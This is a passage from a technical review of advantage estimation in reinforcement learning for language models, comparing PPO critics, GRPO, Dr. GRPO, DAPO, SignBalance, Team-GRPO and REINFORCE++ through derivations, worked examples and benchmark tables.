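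Qi and colleagues tested reference answers and rubrics as extra inputs in variants of BPCO. The reference answer sped up learning on the large mathematics dataset but led to earlier overfitting on the small one. Giving the critic the rubric as input raised its explained variance without improving the policy. The critics in VC-PPO, *VAPO*, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and SAO received neither input, so their results do not depend on information that preference training lacks.

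### Settings and checks

For preference training, $\lambda = 1$ is the safest starting value for both critic and policy. It is consistent with the only preference experiment on the question, and it keeps a weak critic from biasing the policy. If the critic later explains a good share of the variance within prompts, a policy $\lambda$ of 0.99 or a length-adaptive one is worth trying. The reasoning studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that the critic's targets should keep $\lambda = 1$.

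The critic also has to learn faster than the policy. The studies above set its learning rate at two to ten times the policy's, and some also updated it more often. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* made 12 critic updates for each policy update.

| Setting | Starting choice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's initial weights | Reward model or fine-tuned policy, then pretraining with the policy frozen | Average advantage shows no trend across token positions before the first policy update |
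| Length of pretraining | Until explained variance on held-out responses stops rising | Explained variance is above zero and measured against real rewards |
| Critic's $\lambda$ | 1 | Targets equal the rewards earned, including the KL penalty |
| Policy's $\lambda$ | 1, then 0.99 or length-adaptive as a trial | $\lambda^{T-1}$ at typical lengths, which is the final reward's weight at the first token |
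| Critic's learning rate and updates | Two to ten times the policy's rate, or two updates per policy update | Explained variance does not fall as the policy changes, and gradient norms stay steady |
| Range of predictions | Unbounded, unless the reward has known limits | Few predictions lie outside the range of observed rewards |
| Normalisation of advantages | On, and off if the raw advantages become very small | Mean and standard deviation of the advantages before normalisation |

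Some failures that look like a bad critic are programming errors. Lambert lists two that let a run continue without warning: putting the reward at the end of the padded sequence instead of on the last token the policy wrote, and including padding in the critic's loss. Printing the rewards, predictions and advantages for one short response and comparing them with values worked out by hand, as in the five-token table, exposes both errors.

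## Estimating advantages within a group: GRPO

GRPO replaces PPO's critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. As a result, every token of a response gets the same advantage, which depends on the other responses sampled from the policy. Most of the disagreement about GRPO is about dividing rewards by their standard deviation.

### The procedure

The *DeepSeekMath* team dropped the critic to save memory and computation, and because it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when only the finished response gets a score. For each prompt, GRPO therefore works as follows:

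1. Sample $G$ responses from the current policy.
2. Score them with the reward model, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from each and divide by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. Give the result to every token of the response as its advantage.

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} (r_j - \bar r)^2.$$

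GRPO then updates the policy using the clipped objective, averaged first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses. It adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than the reward, so $r_i$ is only the reward model's score.

The original run sampled 64 responses per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). The team also tried a reward model that scores each reasoning step, and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that ended at or after it. This did better than scoring only the finished response. Preference training usually has no step scores, so all tokens of a response share one advantage. This resembles PPO at $\lambda = 1$ with a critic that predicts the same value throughout the response.

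The group mean includes the response's own reward, which a valid baseline must not do. The harm turns out to be trivial. Separating $r_i$ from the other rewards gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j\right).$$

The bracket is the advantage in REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues proposed as an alternative to PPO. Its baseline averages only the other responses, so it adds no bias. Subtracting the full group mean instead multiplies every RLOO advantage by the same factor, 1/2 for two responses and 7/8 for eight, and a higher learning rate makes up for it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out this equivalence, which holds only before the division by $\sigma$.

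### What the division does to a noisy reward

In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.071 for prompt A and 0.707 for prompt B.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, reward minus mean | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Prompt A, GRPO advantage | 0 | 1.414 | −1.414 | 0 |
| Prompt B, reward minus mean | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B, GRPO advantage | −1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 0 |

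(Code that divides by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation, as PyTorch does by default, gives 1.225 instead of 1.414.)

Subtracting each group's mean removes the gap between the prompts, so prompt A's responses no longer benefit from scoring around 2. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then makes a difference of 0.1 on prompt A count as much as a difference of 1 on prompt B.

For preference rewards, subtracting the group mean is easier to justify than dividing by the group standard deviation. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary, so subtracting the mean loses nothing that the loss determines. But the loss does determine the size of the differences between rewards for the same prompt, which the division discards.

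Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies the reward model's errors. Suppose that four responses are equally good and that their scores differ only by errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the mean subtracted, their advantages have an expected mean square of 0.0075, against 0.5 for prompt B. After the division, the mean square is 1 for both groups. Random errors would average out over many prompts, but a reward model's errors depend on the text. If the model gives slightly higher scores to responses that open with a compliment, the compliment determines the ranking whenever the responses are otherwise equal, and GRPO turns that small difference in score into a full-sized update. Such groups become more common as training makes the responses more alike.

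*EFRame* (2025) documents a version of this problem in rewards that combine correctness with a small bonus for length or format. When the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, only the bonus differs, so a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage by being short. The team used purely binary rewards where possible.

A common claim is that a standard deviation near zero makes the advantages explode. It cannot, because the numerator shrinks along with the denominator. Write $d_i = r_i - \bar r$. These deviations sum to zero, so the others must add up to $-d_i$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares sum to at least $d_i^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

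$$G\sigma^2 \;\ge\; d_i^2 + \frac{d_i^2}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,d_i^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |A_i| = \frac{|d_i|}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit on an advantage is 1.73 for four responses, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for 64. A response reaches it when all the others tie, whether it beats them by 0.1 or by 10. A small standard deviation therefore gives noise the same weight as a real difference, but no more. This problem causes no spikes in the advantages, so detecting it means logging each group's standard deviation before the division.

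Implementations usually add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant would reduce the amplification. With a constant of 0.1, the largest advantage would be 0.59 for prompt A and 1.24 for prompt B.

### Easy and hard prompts

With verifiable rewards of 0 or 1, the division acts as a weight on each prompt. Suppose that the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, and that correct responses get an advantage of $a$ on average and wrong ones $b$. Leaving aside clipping and response length, the expected update is

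$$a\,\nabla p + b\,\nabla(1-p) = (a-b)\,\nabla p.$$

The update for a single prompt points towards a higher success rate whichever formula is used for the advantage. The formula only changes the prompt's weight, $a - b$. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt a weight of $(G-1)/G$. With the division, the weight approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. This is 2 for a prompt solved half the time and about 10 for one solved 1% of the time.

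Davis and Recht proved that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the success rate, according to Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% increases this objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, but it can be a reasonable goal for checkable problems, because a developer may care more about first successes on hard problems than about the average success rate.

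*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, states that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rare response in each group. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. The average size is 0.66, whereas every advantage in an evenly split group has size 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the extra weight that evenly split prompts would otherwise have. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 prompts with groups of eight and success rates taken from a real mathematics dataset. In that simulation, the division raised the share of the gradient from prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

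### Groups with identical rewards

If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the reward part of the update. With rewards of 0 or 1, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at a success rate of 0.5, but 43% at a success rate of 0.1 or 0.9.

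In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed that the share of all-correct groups kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the gradient noisier. Their remedy, *dynamic sampling*, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. At a success rate of 0.1 and a group size of eight, this takes about 1.8 times as many responses per update. Yu and colleagues still found that training reached the same accuracy sooner, because it needed fewer updates.

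The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so discarding them doesn't change the direction of the expected update if the loss averages over groups. Discarding them also makes the update larger and less noisy.

Dynamic sampling removes few groups in preference training because a reward model's continuous scores almost never tie. A group of equally good responses stays in the batch, and GRPO divides the tiny differences between their scores by a tiny standard deviation. The closest equivalent would be to discard groups whose standard deviation falls below a threshold, but setting that threshold requires an estimate of the reward model's noise.

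### Response length

GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens before averaging over responses. If a 100-token response has an advantage of +1 and a 900-token response has an advantage of −1, each token in the short response gets nine times the weight of each token in the long one. The policy gradient sums the token terms without dividing by length, so a response's length doesn't affect the weight of its tokens.

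Liu and colleagues describe how this affects response length. Among responses with positive advantages, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly, so the policy learns to give brief correct answers. Its incorrect answers become longer because, among responses with negative advantages, longer ones receive a smaller penalty per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports supporting evidence from a simpler method based on repeated fine-tuning. Outputs were longer when that method trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when it trained on correct ones alone.

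The problem also occurs in PPO implementations. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones, and all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. In preference training, dividing by length favours long responses that score below their group's average. A simple check is to plot the mean length of above-average and below-average responses separately.

### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

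Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". The advantage becomes $r_i - \bar r$, and the loss divides the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum response length. In the running example, the largest advantages are 0.1 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Under both methods, reward and response length rose together at first. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing while Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers on the test problems were also much shorter, and it used fewer tokens for similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues changed both terms at once and reported curves, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Their main result, 43.3% on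 AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model after 27 hours on eight A100 processors, shows that the recipe takes little compute but not that it beats GRPO.

DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but changes other parts of GRPO. It divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. Yu and colleagues made this change because the original loss hardly penalised the gibberish or repetition that very long responses often contained. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with 16 responses to each of 512 prompts.

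| Configuration (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| No loss on responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for responses near the length limit | 41 |
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

The change to the loss added only one point, although Yu and colleagues also credit it with steadier training. Dynamic sampling added eight points. These increments depend on the order in which the changes were added. Each score averages 32 evaluations, which reduces the noise from testing but not the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement came from dynamic sampling, which depends on exact ties, and the treatment of cut-off responses, so DAPO's 20-point gain is a poor guide to what the same changes would do in preference training.

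### Is the group advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues (2026), who find that GRPO comes close to the best possible method of its kind as groups grow.

Yang and colleagues analyse rewards of 0 or 1 with the mean subtracted and no division. They compare the estimate $r_i - \bar r$ with the true advantage $r_i - p$, but only in groups with mixed outcomes, since the others produce no update. With $d = |p - \tfrac12|$, the average error in those groups has size

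$$B_G(d) = \frac{(\frac12 - d)(\frac12 + d)^G - (\frac12 + d)(\frac12 - d)^G}{1 - (\frac12 + d)^G - (\frac12 - d)^G}.$$

For a success rate of 0.1 and eight responses, $d = 0.4$ and

$$B_8(0.4) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9^8 - 0.9 \times 0.1^8}{1 - 0.9^8 - 0.1^8} \approx \frac{0.0430}{0.5695} \approx 0.076.$$

The error arises because a hard prompt yields a mixed group only when at least one response succeeds, so mixed groups have more successes than usual. The all-wrong groups have the opposite error:

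| Groups | Share | Average baseline | Average error of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 43% | 0 | +0.100 |
| Mixed | 57% | 0.176 | −0.076 |
| All | 100% | 0.100 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues state that the error over all groups is zero. The same arithmetic explains their finding that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. The true advantage of a correct answer here is 0.9, but the average estimate is 0.79, which is 0.9 times the factor 7/8 from the RLOO formula. The true advantage of a wrong answer is −0.1. Its estimate averages −0.17 in mixed groups but −0.0875 over all groups, which is also 7/8 of the true value. The expected gradient is therefore correct up to a constant factor, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

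Zhou and colleagues study that gradient. Leaving the division aside and writing $s_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, one can rewrite it as an average over pairs of responses:

$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,s_i \;=\; \frac{1}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \tfrac12 (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

An average of this kind is called a U-statistic, and classical theory splits its error into two parts. The larger part would remain even if the algorithm used the prompt's true expected reward as its baseline, and its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt G$. The other part comes from estimating the baseline and shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/G$. With large groups, GRPO therefore performs almost as well as it would with a perfect critic for each prompt.

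In the earlier toy case with rewards of 5 and 4, a perfect baseline leaves no noise, so all the noise in the group estimate comes from the second part. The true gradient is 0.25, and the group estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25 with two responses and 0.047 with eight.

Both results can be true because Yang and colleagues describe the advantages within a selected set of groups, while Zhou and colleagues describe the gradient over all groups. The selection matters less as groups grow. At a success rate of 0.1, the error in mixed groups falls from 0.076 with 8 responses to 0.023 with 16 and 0.0001 with 64.

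To correct the error, Yang and colleagues track the model's overall success rate during training and use it to give hard prompts more weight. They report consistent gains on five mathematics benchmarks. The expected gradient was already right, so these gains are better evidence that reweighting prompts helps than that removing a bias does.

In preference training, nearly every group contains different scores, so there is no selection and no error of this kind. The error could return if a developer discarded groups with small differences, as Yang and colleagues show for continuous rewards. Dividing by $\sigma$ is a separate source of bias, because a response's own reward affects the $\sigma$ that it is divided by. With continuous rewards, this distorts the comparison between responses to the same prompt as well as the prompt's weight. Hu, Liu and colleagues, who proposed REINFORCE++, state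 a theorem about this bias.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a rule for the group size $G$. The best $G$ depends on the training data and the model's architecture but not on the training budget or the number of updates, and their experiments support this. A developer can therefore choose $G$ in short runs and keep it for a long one, but should choose it again for a new model or dataset.

### Credit for lucky answers

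If only one response in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, the largest possible for a group of that size. A correct response in an evenly split group gets 1. The extra weight helps if the rare success came from good reasoning, but Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that it may have been a guess. On a question with four options, guessing alone should produce four correct responses in 16 on average, yet GRPO gives a correct response the most weight when it is the only one. Guesses can also be right on free-form problems. On the MATH training set, a policy that always answers "2" is right 2.7% of the time.

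Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage $c$ and every wrong one $-c\,n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on MATH and reported the average over eight mathematics benchmarks, a different set for each model:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0 | 38.9 |
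| GRPO | 34.2 | 42.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.2 | 42.5 |
| RLOO | 34.8 | 43.1 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 42.6 |
| SignBalance | 36.6 | 43.8 |

Dr. GRPO and RLOO have proportional advantages, yet their scores differ by about half a point in both columns. Differences of that size may reflect implementation details or chance. SignBalance leads GRPO by more, 2.4 points and 1.0 point, but some of the benchmarks are small. With the smaller model, SignBalance scored 10.8% on AMC, a set of competition problems, compared with 6.0% for GRPO. The scores suggest that the test has 83 problems, which would make the gap four problems. On MATH-500, where guessing helps little, SignBalance scored 53.6%, below GRPO's 56.6%.

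SignBalance's advantages are independent of the mix of correct and wrong responses only for the correct ones, although Wang and colleagues describe them as independent in general. Their formula gives a lone wrong response among 16 an advantage of $-15c$. Compared with GRPO, the method moves weight from hard prompts to easy ones. Yang and colleagues did the opposite, and both groups report gains. The better direction probably depends on how often a correct answer to a hard prompt is a guess.

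Preference training has a similar risk, although there is no correct answer to guess. If one response in a group contains a phrase that the reward model overrates, and the others score about the same as each other, that response receives nearly the maximum advantage.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

So far, a response's reward has depended only on its own text. Some developers instead ask a judge to compare the responses in a group and use each one's share of wins as its reward, or add a bonus for differing from the others. Each response then affects the others' rewards and therefore its own baseline, so the baseline is no longer valid.

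Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out the consequence in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They consider the version of GRPO without the division. Its expected update follows the gradient of

$$\text{own reward} \;-\; \frac{1}{G-1} \times \text{effect on the other responses' total reward}.$$

The second term would need a weight of +1 to raise the group's average reward. GRPO instead favours responses that lower the other responses' rewards.

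This is mostly harmless with a pairwise judge. Each win for one response is a loss for another, so the average reward is fixed at one half and has no gradient. GRPO instead raises the chance of beating a response from the current policy, which is normally what the developer wants. Because the average training reward stays at one half however much the policy improves, measuring progress requires a fixed outside opponent.

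Win shares can also discard the size of the differences between responses before GRPO divides by $\sigma$. If the judge only picks a winner and splits ties, prompts A and B in the running example both produce shares of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If it returns Bradley–Terry probabilities, the best response averages 0.53 on prompt A and 0.78 on prompt B. Keeping the probabilities and dropping the division by $\sigma$ preserves this difference between the prompts.

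Subtracting the group mean weakens diversity bonuses more. If a group has two responses and each gets the same bonus for its distance from the other, the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. With four responses the bonus keeps a third of its intended weight, and with eight it keeps three sevenths. Multiplying the bonus by $2(G-1)/(G-2)$ restores its intended weight in groups of more than two, unless the bonus also depends on each response's quality.

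Gao and colleagues' own repair, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group. With $R(\mathcal{G})$ for the group's total reward and $R(\mathcal{G} \setminus y_i)$ for the total recomputed without response $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal{G} \setminus y_i).$$

Groups of two need a different baseline, because removing one response leaves the other with nothing to be compared to. The method needs no further calls to the reward model for bonuses based on pairwise distances. It does not work for win shares, because their total across the group is constant and the expected update would be zero.

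Gao and colleagues tested it with a learned reward model on open-ended requests, multiplying each response's score by a factor that grew with its distance from the others. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with three seeds per method and evaluated ten responses to each of 400 prompts. With two responses per prompt in training, the results were:

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility of the set | Quality of the first answer |
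|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |

Utility adds up the quality of answers that differ from earlier ones. GRPO produced the best single answers but lost much of the variety that the reward was meant to protect. GRPO had also moved further from the starting model, but when Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal KL divergence, Team-GRPO kept its lead in utility and distinct answers. With eight responses per prompt, Team-GRPO's lead in utility shrank from 1.16 to 0.56.

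## Estimating advantages across the batch: REINFORCE++

REINFORCE++ divides every advantage in a batch by the same standard deviation, whereas GRPO uses a separate one for each prompt. The plain variant of REINFORCE++ has no per-prompt baseline, but the variant "with baseline" uses the group mean, as GRPO does.

### Two algorithms under one name

Hu and colleagues have changed their account of REINFORCE++ since January 2025. They first presented it as REINFORCE with a set of PPO techniques added, and their web page *reinforce plus plus* still describes it that way. In a later version of the paper, they argued that preference training doesn't need a baseline for each prompt. They thought such baselines made the policy overfit the best responses to simple prompts and exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The ninth version nevertheless defines two algorithms, one with a baseline for each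 prompt, and both normalise advantages over the whole batch.

The plain variant works as follows:

1. Sample one response to each prompt in the batch.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. For each token, take the response's score and subtract the KL penalties from that token to the end:

$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

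4. Subtract the batch mean from these values and divide by the batch standard deviation.
5. Update the policy using PPO's clipped objective.

The variant with baseline needs at least two responses per prompt:

1. Sample $G$ responses to each prompt and score them.
2. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
3. Normalise the results over the whole batch:

$$A_i = \frac{(r_i - \bar r_{\text{group}}) - m}{s},$$

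where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group-centred rewards of all responses.

4. Give each response's advantage to all of its tokens.
5. Update the policy using the clipped objective, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

When the mean $m$ is taken over responses, it is always zero because the centred rewards of each group sum to zero. The third step then only divides by $s$. The variant with baseline is therefore GRPO with one standard deviation for the batch instead of one per prompt, apart from a different estimator of the KL divergence and details of how the loss averages over tokens.

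### The running example

The eight rewards in the running example have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.12. After subtracting each prompt's own mean, the standard deviation is 0.50. Ignoring the KL penalty, the advantages are:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, plain | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Prompt B, plain | −1.79 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
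| Prompt A, with baseline | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Prompt B, with baseline | −1.99 | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

The plain variant reinforces every response to prompt A, including the worst one. The best response to prompt B has a reward of 1, which equals the batch average, so its advantage is zero even though people would clearly prefer it to the other three.

With the group baseline, the best response to each prompt gets a positive advantage and the worst a negative one. The difference between these two advantages is ten times as large for prompt B as for prompt A, as it was in the reward model's scores. GRPO gave the best and worst responses advantages of 1.41 and −1.41 for both prompts.

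### Differences between prompts as noise

The plain variant's advantages for prompt A look wrong, but they don't bias the gradient. To see why, write $\mu_x$ for the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$ and $\mu$ for the average over all prompts. A reward minus the overall average has two parts:

$$r - \mu = (r - \mu_x) + (\mu_x - \mu).$$

The first part compares a response with the policy's other responses to the same prompt. The second part is the same for every response to that prompt, so it acts like a baseline and adds zero to the gradient in expectation.

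However, it adds noise. Suppose the policy has two possible responses to a prompt, each with probability one half, and both earn a reward of 2 while the batch average is 1. The true gradient is zero, but the plain variant gives an advantage of +1 to whichever response it samples and makes that response more probable. These changes cancel on average over many updates, but the policy's preference between the two responses still drifts at random. Subtracting the group mean gives both responses an advantage of zero.

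In the running example, the rewards have a variance of 1.25. The difference between the two prompts' averages contributes 1.00 of this, and differences between responses to the same prompt contribute 0.25. About 80% of the plain variant's mean squared advantage is therefore this noise, which carries no information about which response to a prompt was better.

In the blog post *RL from Xuhui's Perspective*, Zhou (2026) questions whether the batch mean is a valid baseline. It isn't a function of the prompt, because it mixes rewards from different prompts. Zhou justifies it as an approximation because the mean of a large batch is close to a constant, and a constant is a valid baseline.

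The plain variant doesn't need that approximation. The algebra that linked GRPO's group mean to RLOO also works for a batch of $B$ responses. Subtracting the batch mean gives $(B-1)/B$ times the difference between a reward and the average of the other rewards, and this factor is about 0.999 for 1,024 responses. The policy sampled those other responses independently, so their average is a valid baseline in a batch of any size. Similar rewards across prompts reduce the noise but are not needed to avoid bias.

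Zhou ranks the methods by how much their baselines reduce variance, with PPO first, then GRPO, REINFORCE++ and plain REINFORCE. The running example gives the same order. Before any scaling, the mean squared advantage is 0.28 with the fairly accurate critic from the earlier PPO example, 0.45 with the group average, 1.64 with the batch average and 2.25 with no baseline. Both averages leave out the response's own reward to make them comparable. PPO's place depends on the critic's accuracy, since a critic that always predicted zero would do no better than no baseline. The ranking covers only the plain variant of REINFORCE++, and the variant with baseline uses the same average as GRPO.

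### More prompts or more responses

The plain variant has one statistical advantage, which is that it can cover more prompts with the same number of responses. This reduces the noise that comes from choosing which prompts go into a batch. Hu and colleagues cite the greater prompt diversity as a reason to use this variant.

A rough calculation shows when this is worth the loss of the group mean. Let $W$ be the variance of a one-response gradient estimate when the baseline is the prompt's true expected reward. Let $D$ be the variance added by differences between prompts' average rewards, and $H$ the variance of the true gradient from one prompt to another. Leaving aside the error in estimating the group mean and any correlation between these parts, a batch of $B$ responses gives

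$$\text{plain, one response per prompt: } \frac{W + D + H}{B}, \qquad \text{with baseline, } G \text{ per prompt: } \frac{W + G\,H}{B}.$$

The variant with a baseline is less noisy when $D$ exceeds $(G-1)H$. With four responses per prompt, this means the noise from reward differences must be more than three times the variation in the gradient between prompts.

That condition probably holds in most preference training. The noise in $D$ moves the policy's weights in many directions, while each prompt's true gradient points in only one, so $D$ tends to be much larger than $H$ unless prompts have very similar average rewards. Using fewer prompts with more responses also worked better in the *VAPO* ablation described earlier, though that was on mathematics and with a critic. The noise does not always make training fail, as the long *FlashREINFORCE* run showed.

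### One standard deviation for the whole batch

REINFORCE++ divides every advantage by the batch standard deviation, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so small differences in score stay small. GRPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each prompt, which enlarges small differences, as it did for prompt A. Zhou defends the separate standard deviations on the grounds that a prompt with scores of 0.5 ± 0.01 shouldn't dominate one with scores from 0 to 1, but GRPO's division enlarges the first prompt's differences.

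Dividing by the batch standard deviation protects the policy from small errors in the reward model only if other prompts in the batch have larger differences in reward. If every prompt resembled prompt A, with centred rewards of 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the batch standard deviation would be 0.071 and the nonzero advantages would be ±1.41, as in GRPO. The same can happen late in training, when responses to many prompts become nearly equal in quality, so the batch standard deviation is worth logging.

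Large errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose that the reward model mistakenly gives the worst response to prompt B a score of −9 instead of −1. With the group baseline, the batch standard deviation rises from 0.50 to 2.87:

| Largest positive advantage | Correct score of −1 | Mistaken score of −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, REINFORCE++ with baseline | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Prompt B, REINFORCE++ with baseline | 1.99 | 1.04 |
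| Prompt A, GRPO | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Prompt B, GRPO | 1.41 | 0.74 |

One bad score weakens the training signal for every other prompt in the batch, while in GRPO it affects only its own group. The outlier's own advantage can also be much larger than in GRPO, where advantages cannot exceed 1.73 with four responses per prompt. For REINFORCE++ with baseline, the limit in a batch of 1,024 responses is $\sqrt{1024 \times 3/4} \approx 27.7$. Hu and colleagues list clipping rewards to a fixed range among their implementation details. Clipping matters more in preference training than with rewards of 0 or 1, because a reward model's scores are unbounded.

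Implementations also have to choose which rewards to use when calculating the standard deviation. According to its documentation, ModelScope's training library ms-swift uses group-centred rewards for REINFORCE++ with baseline and the original rewards for GRPO. The two standard deviations are equal within a single group, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the spread, but they differ over a whole batch. In the running example they are 0.50 and 1.12, so using the original rewards would make every advantage less than half as large. The advantages' relative sizes would stay the same, and a higher learning rate would largely compensate.

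The batch mean and standard deviation can be computed over responses or over tokens. Hu and colleagues described normalising token-level advantages in the earlier version of the paper, but the ninth version computes both statistics over all samples. The two methods give the same result when responses have equal lengths and the KL penalty is zero.

Because the baseline is an average over tokens, longer responses move it closer to their own rewards. If responses to prompt A have 100 tokens each and responses to prompt B have 300, the baseline is 0.5 instead of 1.0. In the plain variant, this raises the advantage of an average response to A from 0.89 to 1.41, and that of the best response to B from 0 to 0.47.

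In the variant with baseline, averaging over tokens can undo part of the group centring. If longer responses tend to score above their group's average, the token average $m$ of the centred rewards is positive. Subtracting $m$ then gives a small negative advantage to every response in a group whose rewards are all equal. Computing $m$ over responses, or not subtracting it, avoids this.

### The theorem about GRPO's bias

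Hu and colleagues justify the batch standard deviation by a theorem that GRPO's advantage is biased for any group size. They write each reward in a group as $r_i = \mu_x + \varepsilon_i$, where the deviations $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. They call an advantage estimator unbiased if its expected value, given the response's own deviation, equals that deviation:

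$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid \varepsilon_i] = \varepsilon_i.$$

The proof rests on the group's variance, which GRPO estimates from the same rewards that it is about to scale. Write $S^2$ for that estimate. Its expected value, given response $i$'s deviation, is

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2 \mid \varepsilon_i] = \frac{G-1}{G^2}\left(\varepsilon_i^2 + (G-1)\sigma^2\right).$$

An unusual reward therefore increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With four responses, the expected group variance is four times as large when response $i$ is three standard deviations from the mean as when it is at the mean. In a batch of 1,024 independent rewards, the same change raises the expected variance by only 0.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage cannot equal the raw deviation on average, and that their own estimator is effectively unbiased when the batch is large enough.

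The definition of bias is too strict to support that comparison. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the raw deviations by ten but leaves an advantage divided by a standard deviation unchanged, so no such estimator can match the raw deviation at both scales. This includes REINFORCE++, whose advantage in the theorem's setting approaches $\varepsilon_i/\sigma$, not $\varepsilon_i$, as the batch grows. REINFORCE++ is unbiased only if the definition allows a constant factor.

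One step of the proof is also wrong. It assumes that the other responses' deviations cancel because they are equally likely to be positive or negative. But flipping their signs while response $i$ stays the same changes the group's standard deviation, so the terms don't cancel. For example, with two responses and normally distributed rewards, the proof's formula gives an infinite expected advantage for almost every response, whereas GRPO's actual advantage is always +1 or −1.

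With two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO use only their ranking and ignore how much better one was. A response's expected advantage is then its probability of beating another response from the policy minus its probability of losing.

With more than two responses, GRPO's advantages retain some information about the size of reward differences, but their scale depends on the rewards in the group. GRPO gives a response that beats three tied ones an advantage of 1.73 whether its lead is 1 or 0.1. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by a batch standard deviation of 0.5 would give advantages of 1.50 and 0.15.

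Larger groups reduce this variation within a prompt because they make the estimated standard deviation more accurate. The scale still differs between prompts because GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards.

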